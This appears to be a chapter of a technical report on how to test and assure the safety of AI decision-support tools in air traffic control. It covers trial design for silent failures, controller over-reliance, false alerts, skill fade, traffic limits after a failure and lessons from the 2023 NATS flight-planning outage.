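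A fair test of sudden loss compares controllers who lose the assistant with controllers who have worked without it all along. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* defines the "out-of-the-loop" problem as people performing worse by hand after full automation fails than people who were already working by hand. The timing of the loss also matters. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, describes CODA, a European project on an assistant that takes on or hands back tasks as conditions change. If such an assistant takes on the most tasks when the controller is busiest, a failure in quiet traffic would be a very lenient test.

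### The first failure

An assistant good enough to put into service will fail rarely, so most of its failures will occur when the controller has not seen one for a long time. In the earlier go-around example, each controller saw a false alert about once every three years. The first unexpected failure in a simulator trial is the closest match to this situation. After that, the participant knows the researchers are staging failures and starts checking for them.

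Suppose 30 controllers each face ten silent failures in a day, again with illustrative numbers. Twelve miss the first conflict, and three miss each of the other nine. Overall, they miss 39 of 300 conflicts, or 13%, but they miss 40% of the first conflicts, when they aren't expecting a failure. An assessor who reports only the 13% is mostly reporting how well controllers do after the first failure has alerted them.

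Each controller can supply only one such observation, so the test needs many controllers. With 12 misses among 30 controllers, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 23% to 59%. If a separate group faces the same conflict without the assistant, about 30 controllers per group give a good chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 per group.

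If every available controller tries the prototype and sees it fail, the provider will have none left who can be surprised by the final version. Controllers on the same watch talk to each other, so even those who haven't taken part may hear what to expect. A sensible provider would keep some controllers out of the prototype trials. Researchers can still be honest with participants by telling them that the assistant makes mistakes but not when it will make them.

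In the classic study of unreliable conflict detection, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested fully qualified, experienced controllers in simulated "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes and share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This is good evidence that an aid can make experienced controllers perform worse than they would without it, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because it concerns one conflict in one imagined future system.

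The same design can test remedies. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training controllers in the strengths and limitations of AI agents. If half the participants received this training before they first encountered a failure and half did not, comparing the two groups' misses would show whether the training works.

### What to record

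A conflict should count as missed if the controller has not noticed it by the last moment at which a routine clearance would still work. A conflict noticed only ten seconds before the aircraft meet, for example, should be counted as missed.

Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out missed conflicts. Suppose controllers alone find 95 of 100 conflicts, on average 60 seconds after the conflict becomes detectable. With a silent assistant, they find only 80. The additional conflicts they miss are the ones that would have taken longest to find, so their average falls to 50 seconds and they appear faster. Counting each missed conflict as if it were found at a 240-second deadline gives averages of 69 seconds alone and 88 seconds with the silent assistant.

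A controller's response to advice is rarely a simple yes or no. In a trial that Westin, Borst and colleagues reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, controllers could accept an advised heading unchanged, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, change its altitude instead, or (at one of the two sites) reject the advice. A small adjustment might correct a bad turn or leave it just as bad, so researchers also need to record the resulting separation. Westin and colleagues measured how far this separation differed from what the software had proposed.

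A controller may rate their workload lower because the assistant has taken over some of the work, or because they have stopped checking its advice. Eye movements can help distinguish the two, since they show whether the controller looked at both aircraft before accepting the advice. They can't show whether a controller who looked at an altitude took it in, but they are still useful because a controller who never looked needs a different remedy from one who looked and misjudged.

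Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for this kind of testing. Strickland and colleagues found no significant association between participants' trust ratings and how much the advice helped or hurt them. With 24 participants and a strict significance threshold, they could have detected only a correlation above about 0.55, so a weaker link may exist. Even so, an assessor shouldn't treat a reassuring average trust score as evidence that controllers are checking the advice.

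Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, used several of these measures with controllers in another simulation of future traffic. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance fell significantly with an imperfect aid, and they felt more confident of managing without it than users of the reliable aid did. Controllers did somewhat worse with an aid that tended to miss conflicts than with one that tended to give false alarms, but the difference was only marginally significant.

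### How wrong advice enters a decision

Strickland and colleagues gave up realism to collect a large number of decisions. Their 24 participants were psychology students and members of the public aged 18 to 37, none recruited as controllers. Each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft. The two aircraft in each pair flew level at 37,000 feet on perpendicular tracks, and participants had eight seconds to say whether they would conflict. Conflicting pairs would pass within 1.5 miles of each other, much like BAW123 and AEU666, and the rest would pass 8.5 to 10 miles apart. On half the trials, the display showed advice that was wrong one time in ten.

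| | With advice | Without advice, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct: right answers | 94% | 89% |
| Advice correct: time to a right answer | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Advice wrong: right answers | 73% | 89% |
| Advice wrong: time to a right answer | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Since the advice was right 90% of the time, participants with advice were right on about 92% of trials overall. If people treated a less accurate aid the same way, the 5-point gain from good advice and the 16-point loss from bad advice would cancel out when the advice was right about 76% of the time. So the finding that people do better on average with an imperfect aid is consistent with Metzger and Parasuraman's result that controllers did worse on a particular conflict.

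Response times helped to show how the advice affected decisions. In the model that Strickland and colleagues fitted, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up separately, and the first to reach a threshold decides the answer. Advice could speed up the build-up of evidence for the recommended answer or slow it for the other one. Correct advice did not make people faster, as would be expected if it mainly sped up the recommended answer. Wrong advice made right answers almost half a second slower, which fits with advice mainly slowing the other answer. In the fitted model, most of the effect also came from this slowing.

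The difference matters for over-reliance because advice that only holds back the opposing answer cannot trigger a decision by itself, so people still have to take in something from the display. Strickland and colleagues see this as a way to benefit from advice while limiting the damage when it is wrong. However, people take longer to decide when they correctly resist bad advice, which is a problem when time is short.

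Several features of the experiment encouraged this caution. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes, lost more money for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, and learned of every error immediately. The aid was also about as accurate as they were. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people might base decisions entirely on an aid they know to be better than they are. People may therefore behave quite differently with an assistant that is right 999 times in 1,000.

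Participants who gained most from good advice also tended to lose most from bad advice, with a correlation of 0.79. If a manager selects controllers by how much they improve with a working assistant, the manager may be picking those who will do worst when it fails.

### Is the pair better than its members?

A controller who treats every pair of aircraft as a conflict will never miss one, so the share of conflicts caught is not enough to compare the pair with either member alone. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell conflicts from safe pairs from the willingness to call something a conflict. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of conflicts caught, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of safe pairs wrongly called conflicts:

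sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means readiness to call conflicts, and a positive c means reluctance. Here are two designs for the same illustrative assistant.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
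|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Assistant alone | 92% | 8% | 2.81 | 0 |
| Together, design A | 95% | 19% | 2.52 | −0.38 |
| Together, design B | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

Both designs raise the hit rate to 95%. With design A, the controller intervenes more readily but is no better at telling conflicts from safe pairs, and could have achieved much the same result alone by being more cautious. Only design B makes the controller and assistant together perform better than either does alone.

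If the controller and the assistant made independent errors and pooled all their information, their combined d′ would be the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, or 3.80 here. Even design B falls short of that, and a pair that tends to err on the same conflicts will fall further short.

The same theory can show whether people rely on advice too much or too little. In the experiment by Strickland and colleagues, the advice was wrong on randomly chosen trials, so its errors were independent of the participants'. Suppose a participant has no bias and is right 89% of the time alone. If they used the advice ideally to get as many answers right as possible, they would be right 98% of the time when the advice was correct and 63% when it was wrong, or 95% overall. The real participants were right 73% of the time when the advice was wrong, so by this standard they relied on it too little.

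But the experiment's scoring deducted nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice. An ideal user aiming for the highest score would have been right 93% of the time when the advice was correct and 84% of the time when it was wrong. By this second standard, the participants relied on the advice too much, although nobody had told them the exact penalties. A drop in performance when the assistant is wrong therefore does not prove over-reliance. The assessor first has to decide how much worse a missed conflict is than an unnecessary turn.

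### False alerts in live traffic

Half the pairs in that experiment were conflicts, while in a real sector most pairs of aircraft are never in conflict. Suppose 10 pairs in 10,000 are real conflicts. A tool with design B's hit and false-alarm rates would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. For even half its alerts to be genuine, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 1,000.

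False alerts are common in live operations too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at US en-route centres and 44% at approach facilities were nuisances. They based this partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so the estimate may include some genuine alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 alerts over 11 months in upper airspace in West Africa, of which expert reviewers judged 313 to be false.

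Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, found no evidence that false alerts produce the widely expected "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers respond late or not at all to genuine alerts. They used radar records of 495 alerts from US en-route centres, of which 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more non-responses, but the study did not find that these were to genuine alerts or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

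This study is better evidence about everyday alerts than a laboratory experiment would be, because working controllers were handling real traffic. But it is too small to rule out a cry-wolf effect large enough to matter. About 270 of the alerts were genuine, and even if controllers had responded to every one, the true rate of ignored genuine alerts could be as high as 1.1%. In the earlier example, wrongly dismissing 2% of genuine alerts and searching slightly less carefully were together enough to cancel the assistant's whole benefit.

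The result also seems to conflict with the concern about desensitised controllers in the Washington tower, but the different settings may explain this. En-route controllers usually watch a conflict develop over minutes, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. Near an airport, aircraft routinely and legally pass close together, and an alert may leave only seconds to respond. Wickens and colleagues found that even en route, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them and complied less readily when it did. An assistant could help most with these conflicts, but false alerts about them are also the hardest to recognise.

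Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more conflicts. Rovira and Parasuraman's marginal result suggests that misses may be worse, so a provider can't assume that the change is safe. The record from West Africa is an extreme case in which almost any reduction in false alerts would seem worthwhile, but it includes only two genuine alerts in 11 months, too few to show how controllers respond to them.

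### Advice in the controller's own style

Recent trials have mostly studied recommendations, and the usual worry has been that controllers will reject them. One proposed remedy is to match the advice to the way each controller already works. In the MUFASA project, described by Westin and colleagues, researchers showed sixteen controllers disguised replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as a machine's. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded faster, than advice that differed from their own solutions. Yet they still rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases, according to *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*, a follow-up that examined whether the controllers were inconsistent over time or biased against the supposed source.

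MAHALO, the European project behind the trial by Westin and colleagues, replaced the replays with machine learning. It recruited 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden, with 4 to 36 years' experience, and analysed results from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received advice that was matched to the individual, matched to the group, or "optimal", meaning computed without regard to anyone's preferences. The display showed the advised heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe options, or both with a written explanation. Each controller saw every combination of advice and display once in each of two traffic scenarios, making 18 runs.

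The effects of matching were inconsistent. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice than with advice supposedly in their own style, but in one Swedish scenario they clearly preferred personal or group advice to the optimal advice. The optimal advice aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 miles apart in Italy and about 10.5 miles apart in Sweden. Controllers tended to respond better when this distance was close to the margin they normally left.

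The personalised advice was also not closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they instead constructed each model from six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way every time. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that separation margins matter to controllers, but weak evidence for or against personalisation itself.

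Later work has not settled the question. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that personalisation is important for acceptance. In one reviewed trial, controllers accepted 77.8% of matching advice and 66.7% of other advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another trial compared only two controllers, and the more experienced one accepted the other's solution only when it looked the same as their own.

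de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, points the other way for a related decision, choosing which flights to hand over to automation. Maastricht controllers largely agreed on which flights were the most and least complex, so a scheme for allocating flights may not need adjusting to individuals. In the first of de Rooij's simulator experiments, the controllers could delegate any flight they liked and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Under-use can evidently be as real a problem as over-reliance.

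Matching may also reduce safety in a way that none of these acceptance figures would show. A model trained on one controller's solutions may learn to overlook the same things as that controller, and the two would then be more likely to fail together. A controller who tends to overlook slow climbers would receive advice that overlooks them too, and would have less reason than usual to question it because it looks familiar. According to the survey, advice designed to win acceptance could lead to over-trust, a risk that researchers have not widely considered for air traffic control.

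### Explanations

In MAHALO, displays that explained the software's advice more fully had no significant overall effect, though the results leaned towards less acceptance with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations showed controllers the software's target separation, so those who preferred a different margin could see what they disliked. They conclude that an explanation should help the controller make an informed decision, whether or not that means accepting the advice.

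They are right, so acceptance is the wrong measure of success. Suppose an explanation lowers acceptance of good advice from 90% to 85% and acceptance of bad advice from 60% to 20%. Controllers have become much better at telling good advice from bad. But MAHALO did not include deliberately wrong advice, and in a trial without any, the only visible effect would be the fall from 90% to 85%, so the explanation would look like a failure.

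Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested explanations with 21 people. About half were experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and the rest were students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a computed solution for up to a minute and then drew their own. The plainest display showed only the solution. A second added a heat map of safe and dangerous paths, and a third presented the solution as a step-by-step story, with alternatives.

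In easy scenarios, participants rated the plain solution 4.56 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.67 with the heat map and 3.56 with the story. Their ratings of how well they understood why the software had chosen the solution were almost the same for all three, and in hard scenarios they were identical, at 3.44. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation, but the differences are tiny, and the averages are all close to multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from nine people. A real rise in confidence without better understanding would be unwelcome. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary.

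In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) asked expert controllers in workshops what an adaptive assistant may take over, how far ahead it should announce a change and which explanations it should show. Such workshops are a good way to design an assistant worth testing, but researchers still need to measure what controllers do when the assistant is wrong.

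Who takes part also affects how far the results apply. The survey on personalised advice describes undergraduates who, after three hours of training, chose speed changes for 19% of their solutions, although professional controllers rarely use them. Students may be adequate for studying how advice affects a simple judgement, since the mechanism is probably general. They are a poor guide to how often licensed controllers accept a bad turn, because spotting one requires knowing what a good turn looks like.

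### What a clean result proves

Suppose a controller faces 20 conflicts with a new assistant and misses none. If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, p is 0.139. A pair that misses one conflict in seven would still complete 20 trials without a miss about one time in twenty. For larger n, p is very close to 3 ÷ n. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a simulator can present ten conflicts an hour and stay realistic.

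| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,000 hours |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or about 47,000 if one miss occurs. If all eight controllers in the JARVIS trial of AI advice had faced a first unexpected failure and coped, the true rate of not coping could still have been as high as 31%.

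Even these numbers are optimistic, because trials with the same person aren't independent. If 20 controllers do 1,500 trials each, and results from the same controller have a correlation of just 0.01, the 30,000 trials provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.01% to 0.16%. Strickland and colleagues collected 57,600 decisions in about 72 hours of sessions, but only by reducing each decision to a two-second judgement about one pair of aircraft.

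Simulation can measure controller behaviour that is common once the assistant has failed, but it can't directly establish that the two together are safe enough, because the failure rates involved are far too low. In the illustrative trial, 12 of 30 controllers missed the first conflict that the assistant did not flag. If the developer's tests on recorded traffic show that the assistant misses 1 conflict in 1,000, the pair misses about 4 in 10,000. Uncertainty about the controllers alone gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 conflicts to see 12 such joint failures occur naturally.

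This shortcut works only if the staged failures resemble the real ones. If the assistant mostly fails on hard conflicts and the researchers stage failures on easy ones, the 40% figure will be too low. The assessor should choose failures from the assistant's known errors and combine the rates separately for each class of conflict.

The time before the first failure is harder to reproduce. Participants in a trial may work with the assistant for a few hours before it fails, while controllers in service may have had months of good advice. By then, they may check the advice less and be less skilled at working unaided, so the 40% could be an underestimate for them. To find out, the provider has to keep testing controllers after the assistant has become part of their normal work.

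## Checking that controllers can still take over

Trials held before an assistant enters service use controllers who learned to work without it. Once the assistant does part of the job, those controllers get less practice at that part, and their successors may never learn it. The human contribution to reliability measured at introduction can therefore shrink over the years, even if the software never changes.

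The loss matters most when the assistant stops working. Suppose an assistant cuts the hypothetical sector's losses of separation from 25 a year to 15, and is out of service 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year (all figures are illustrative). About 100 of the year's 20,000 conflicts fall in those hours. If controllers still leave only 1 in 1,000 unresolved, the outages add 0.1 losses of separation a year. If lack of practice, surprise and heavier traffic raise that rate to 1 in 10, the outages add 10 a year, which cancels the assistant's entire benefit.

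### How skills fade

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators are likely to become less skilled because watching gives them no practice in controlling, yet they tend to take over when something is already wrong and the work requires more skill than usual.

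An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, waits to see the result and then corrects it. Each correction adds work. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to prevent this.

Even a fully skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge reports that plant operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. A controller taking over from software would often have much less time. In the earlier example, BAW123 and AEU666 were ten minutes from crossing. A provider also can't assume that the controller was watching closely all along. According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half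 an hour when very little happens.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If a provider replaces 5% of its controllers each year (an illustrative rate), then after ten years 40% of its controllers will never have worked without the assistant, and after twenty years 64%.

This argument comes mostly from process plants, and skill loss in controllers has rarely been measured directly. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone at NLR examined ways to measure it with five military controllers in a simulator (*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*), so the research is at an early stage. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, lists manual conflict resolution and decisions under pressure among the skills at risk. Its list is an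 informed concern rather than a measurement, and it comes from an organisation whose members' jobs would change.

Cockpit prototypes give some idea of how much work people would have to take over at once if automation failed. Kirwan describes one that finds alternative airports in less than a minute when bad weather closes the destination. A crew working by hand takes 12 to 15 minutes. If the tool failed halfway through a diversion, the crew would have to do that work themselves, and might take longer after years of relying on it. Kirwan also notes that a sudden event can startle a pilot enough to disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The Washington tower had less than 30 seconds of warning, so a similar reaction in a controller would use up most of that time.

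### Supervising an agent or weighing its advice

Procter and Rouncefield describe how controllers might either supervise an AI agent while it controls the sector or control the sector themselves with the help of its recommendations. They warn that supervising could erode controllers' skills, because they would no longer routinely use all of them.

They add that controllers in the UK must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to remain qualified on their sector. Those hours could provide very different amounts of practice, depending on the controller's role. The table uses illustrative figures: five conflicts an hour, a controller who rejects 10% of recommendations, and a supervisor who steps in on 2% of conflicts.

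| Arrangement | Conflicts in 14 hours | Solutions the controller works out |
|---|---|---|
| Controller works by hand | 70 | 70 |
| Agent recommends | 70 | 7 |
| Agent controls, controller supervises | 70 | 1 or 2 |

Automation that only recommends solutions is better for controllers' practice, because they still judge every solution and give every instruction. But it takes away most of the problem-solving. Bainbridge argues that people react more slowly when they follow a computer's advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice in thinking the problem through.

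A provider could ask controllers to form their own plan before the advice appears, which would restore all 70. But this takes time, and Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Doing this for part of each shift seems more realistic than doing it all the time.

Some tools fall between the two arrangements. Kirwan describes a tower prototype that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway, and carries out a change if the controller does nothing for a short time. Controllers said they would probably use it only when workload was high, partly to avoid losing their skills. They would then keep their practice in light traffic but lose it in heavy traffic, when a failure would be hardest to handle.

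There is a reasonable case for counting some supervising time towards the 14 hours. A supervisor stays familiar with the sector's routes and usual problems, and supervising an agent is a skill that also needs practice. But if supervising counted in full, a controller could remain qualified for years while solving one or two conflicts a month. Separate minimums for supervising and for controlling by hand would avoid this. For a controller who spends 80 hours a month at the display (again illustrative), 14 hours by hand would still let the agent control the sector for more than four-fifths of the time.

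Hours are also a crude measure of practice. Fourteen quiet night hours with one conflict each give a fifth of the practice shown in the table. Fourteen hours is also a regulatory minimum, and Procter and Rouncefield cite no evidence that it would be enough for someone who supervises an agent for the rest of the month.

### The capacity trap

An assistant that works well gives the provider a reason to accept more traffic. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared people and software resolving conflicts at one, two and three times current traffic levels, and found significant safety benefits from the automation. But if traffic rises to a level that controllers can manage only with the assistant, they cannot safely take over when it fails.

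Suppose a sector accepts 60 aircraft an hour with the assistant, a controller alone can handle 40, and cutting the inflow takes 20 minutes (illustrative figures, like the rest of this example). The number of aircraft too many is:

excess = (traffic − unaided capacity) × time to cut the inflow

This gives (60 − 40) × ⅓, or about 7 aircraft. They can't stop and wait, so somebody has to put them in holding patterns or send them through other sectors, which adds work for people who are already overloaded.

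The 7 aircraft all arrive after the failure. If each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, another 12 are already there when the assistant stops. A controller handling 40 aircraft an hour would normally have 8 in the sector at once.

Over time the gap can widen from both sides, as traffic grows and unaided capacity falls.

| Situation (illustrative) | Traffic per hour | Unaided capacity per hour | Time to cut inflow | Aircraft too many |
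|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant introduced, traffic unchanged | 40 | 40 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| Traffic raised | 60 | 40 | 20 minutes | 7 |
| Skills have faded | 60 | 30 | 20 minutes | 10 |
| Skills have faded, slow response | 60 | 30 | 40 minutes | 20 |

A provider can turn the formula round to set a traffic limit. If the sector can absorb a few extra aircraft for a short time, for example because a second controller is on call, then:

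traffic limit = unaided capacity + spare room ÷ time to cut the inflow

With room for 3 extra aircraft, the limit is 40 + 3 ÷ ⅓, or 49 aircraft an hour. Halving the time it takes to cut the inflow would raise the limit to 58, almost the full 60. A provider may therefore gain more usable capacity by finding a faster way to restrict traffic than by improving the assistant.

The controllers' federation, IFATCA, is stricter. Its *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) sets out a policy that controllers responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their area safely if their tools fail. It also calls for a risk assessment of whether they could intervene, taking account of capacity, complexity and backup systems. Read literally, this policy would limit the sector to about 40 aircraft an hour, giving up the extra capacity but keeping the lower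 workload and better conflict detection. The limit of 49 is defensible only if the spare room exists on the day, which the provider has to test.

### The UK failure of August 28, 2023

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened when the UK lost the system that processes flight plans for its controllers and had to fall back on people. The route of a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included two waypoints coded DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and disconnected itself to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also disconnected itself, so both were out of action within about 20 seconds.

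Staff began entering flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours, but this became less accurate as flights changed their routes, speeds and levels. Staff therefore gave priority to updating the data for flights already in the air, and NATS had to limit new flights.

| Local time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
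|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems fail | No limit |
| 11:00 | First limits take effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Limits tighten | 60 |
| 13:00 | Limits tighten again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits | Rising |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limits | No limit |

Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result of the failure, but it reduced capacity. It affected more than 700,000 people. Travel Weekly's *Report issued into August 2023 bank holiday air traffic control meltdown* breaks this down into 300,000 people affected by cancellations, 95,000 by delays of more than three hours, and 300,000 by shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million.

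The panel asked NATS whether more manual capacity would have helped. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic processing would require about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million a year, and would cause more data-entry errors. Even if those staff had prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if a failure this large happened at least once every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that manual entry on that scale wasn't justified, but told NATS to look for smaller ways to keep more airspace open. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026) reports that all 34 of the panel's recommendations are now complete or part of ongoing practice.

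The day's events are good evidence that a provider can protect safety by reducing traffic, but much weaker evidence that controllers could take over from an AI agent, because the failed system supplied flight data and made none of the controllers' decisions. The stored data also gave NATS almost two and a half hours before the first limits took effect. Controllers would not have that time if an agent failed while resolving conflicts minute by minute.

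The timing also suggests that 20 minutes may be too short to cut the inflow. The limits began 17 minutes after NATS's first formal contact with EUROCONTROL. They applied only to aircraft that had not yet taken off, and only at airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights already on their way kept coming.

### Testing the fallback

Two recent sets of guidance bear on how to prepare for this. Kirwan's requirements take the form of questions for a design team, and several concern failure:

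- If the AI unexpectedly hands back control, does the person have enough information to take over safely?
- Are there enough skilled staff to recover the situation?
- Have users seen the AI give wrong advice in simulator training?
- Can they check the true state of affairs on displays that the AI doesn't filter?

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), written for the FAA, covers AI that generates alerts, helps to diagnose faults or recommends plans. Its focus is decision-support tools, so it applies more directly to an agent that recommends than to one that controls. Procter and Rouncefield cite both works for the warning about skill loss under supervision.

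Simulator trials have covered only part of Kirwan's list. Pilots and controllers tried the three prototypes and noticed when something was wrong, which was usually caused by an error in the tool's database. But they knew they were using prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise when the AI was misbehaving. Design teams typically went through the questions in a day, so many of the answers are their judgements rather than measurements. Most of the prototypes were too early in development for the teams to answer the questions on training and staffing, which matter most for keeping skills up.

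A provider therefore has to test the fallback itself, starting with takeover time, which should be measured from when the assistant fails rather than from when the controller notices. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) considered a lost connection between the tower tool and its display. The display stops updating, and the controller doesn't know that the sequence has changed. They analysed this case on paper, without timing anyone, but it shows why a takeover includes noticing the failure. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

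In a simulator, the assessor can stop the assistant without warning and record when the controller notices, when they can name every pair of aircraft in conflict, and when they give the first correct instruction. The slow results matter more than the average. If controllers take five minutes on average but one in ten takes eleven minutes (illustrative times), the slow controller would be too late for BAW123 and AEU666.

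These drills should be part of ordinary refresher training, so that controllers don't know which session will include a failure. Staging failures in live traffic would be dangerous, and Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the system. One surprise per controller per year gives limited evidence, because even if all 30 controllers in a unit pass, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Takeover times are more informative than passes and failures, because a gradual rise over the years can appear before anyone fails.

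The drill should also include the people who restrict traffic. In August 2023, NATS first formally contacted EUROCONTROL more than two hours after the failure. If the provider's traffic limit assumes that traffic can be reduced within 20 minutes, someone has to time the whole process, from the controller's call for help until fewer aircraft enter the sector.

Between drills, a provider might be able to use a short test of how well controllers detect conflicts by hand. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, examined whether this skill predicts how well people respond when automatic detection fails in simulated air traffic control. A provider would need to establish that link for its own controllers before substituting the test for a full drill.

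Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions if that is impractical. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on controlling. These proposals are sensible, but none specifies a tested number of hours of practice. Live practice also has to stay within the amount of traffic controllers can handle unaided, so they can rehearse the overload after a failure only in a simulator. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault.

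The provider should then measure unaided capacity again every year and lower the traffic limit if that capacity has fallen. The sample has to include controllers who have never worked without the assistant, because a test that uses only experienced volunteers would repeat the original problem.

### Warning signs in service

Between tests, assessors can use the assistant's logs to see whether controllers are still checking its work. Kirwan asks whether logs are available after a failure, but they are just as useful before one. The clearest warning sign is that controllers accept nearly all of the assistant's advice, provided the assessor knows roughly how often that advice is wrong.

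Suppose tests on recorded traffic show that 1% of recommendations are bad, and controllers in service accept 99.8% of all recommendations. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are bad and controllers reject only 20. Even if all 20 were bad, controllers still accepted 80 bad ones. An acceptance rate of 98% would be less alarming, but it wouldn't prove that controllers were checking well, because all 200 rejected recommendations could have been good.

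Other signs are worth tracking together. Controllers may accept advice faster than they could have looked at both aircraft, intervene less often although the traffic has not become easier, or stop switching the assistant off in quiet periods. Each sign could have a harmless cause, such as a software update that improved the advice, but a provider that sees several at once should hold the next drill earlier than planned.

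A sudden fall in use is dangerous too. Many of the pilots and controllers in Kirwan's trials said that one serious mistake would permanently break their trust and lead them to stop using the tool. If controllers stopped using the assistant in a sector accepting 60 aircraft an hour, they would be in the capacity trap even though the assistant still worked. The traffic limit should therefore depend on whether controllers are using the assistant as well as whether it is running.

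Kirwan considers monitoring critical in the first 6 to 12 months, because most AI systems are learning systems. That period is the right time to look for software faults and early misunderstandings, but it is too soon to see most of the skill loss. With 5% of controllers replaced each year, 95% of the staff at the end of the first year would still be controllers who had learned the job without the assistant.

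## Making and judging the safety case

After mapping the barriers, estimating the error rates and running the trials, an assessor has to present the results in a form that someone else can check, usually a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that a system, or a change to it, is acceptably safe. The provider starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A reviewer, usually from the regulator, then looks for flaws in the argument.

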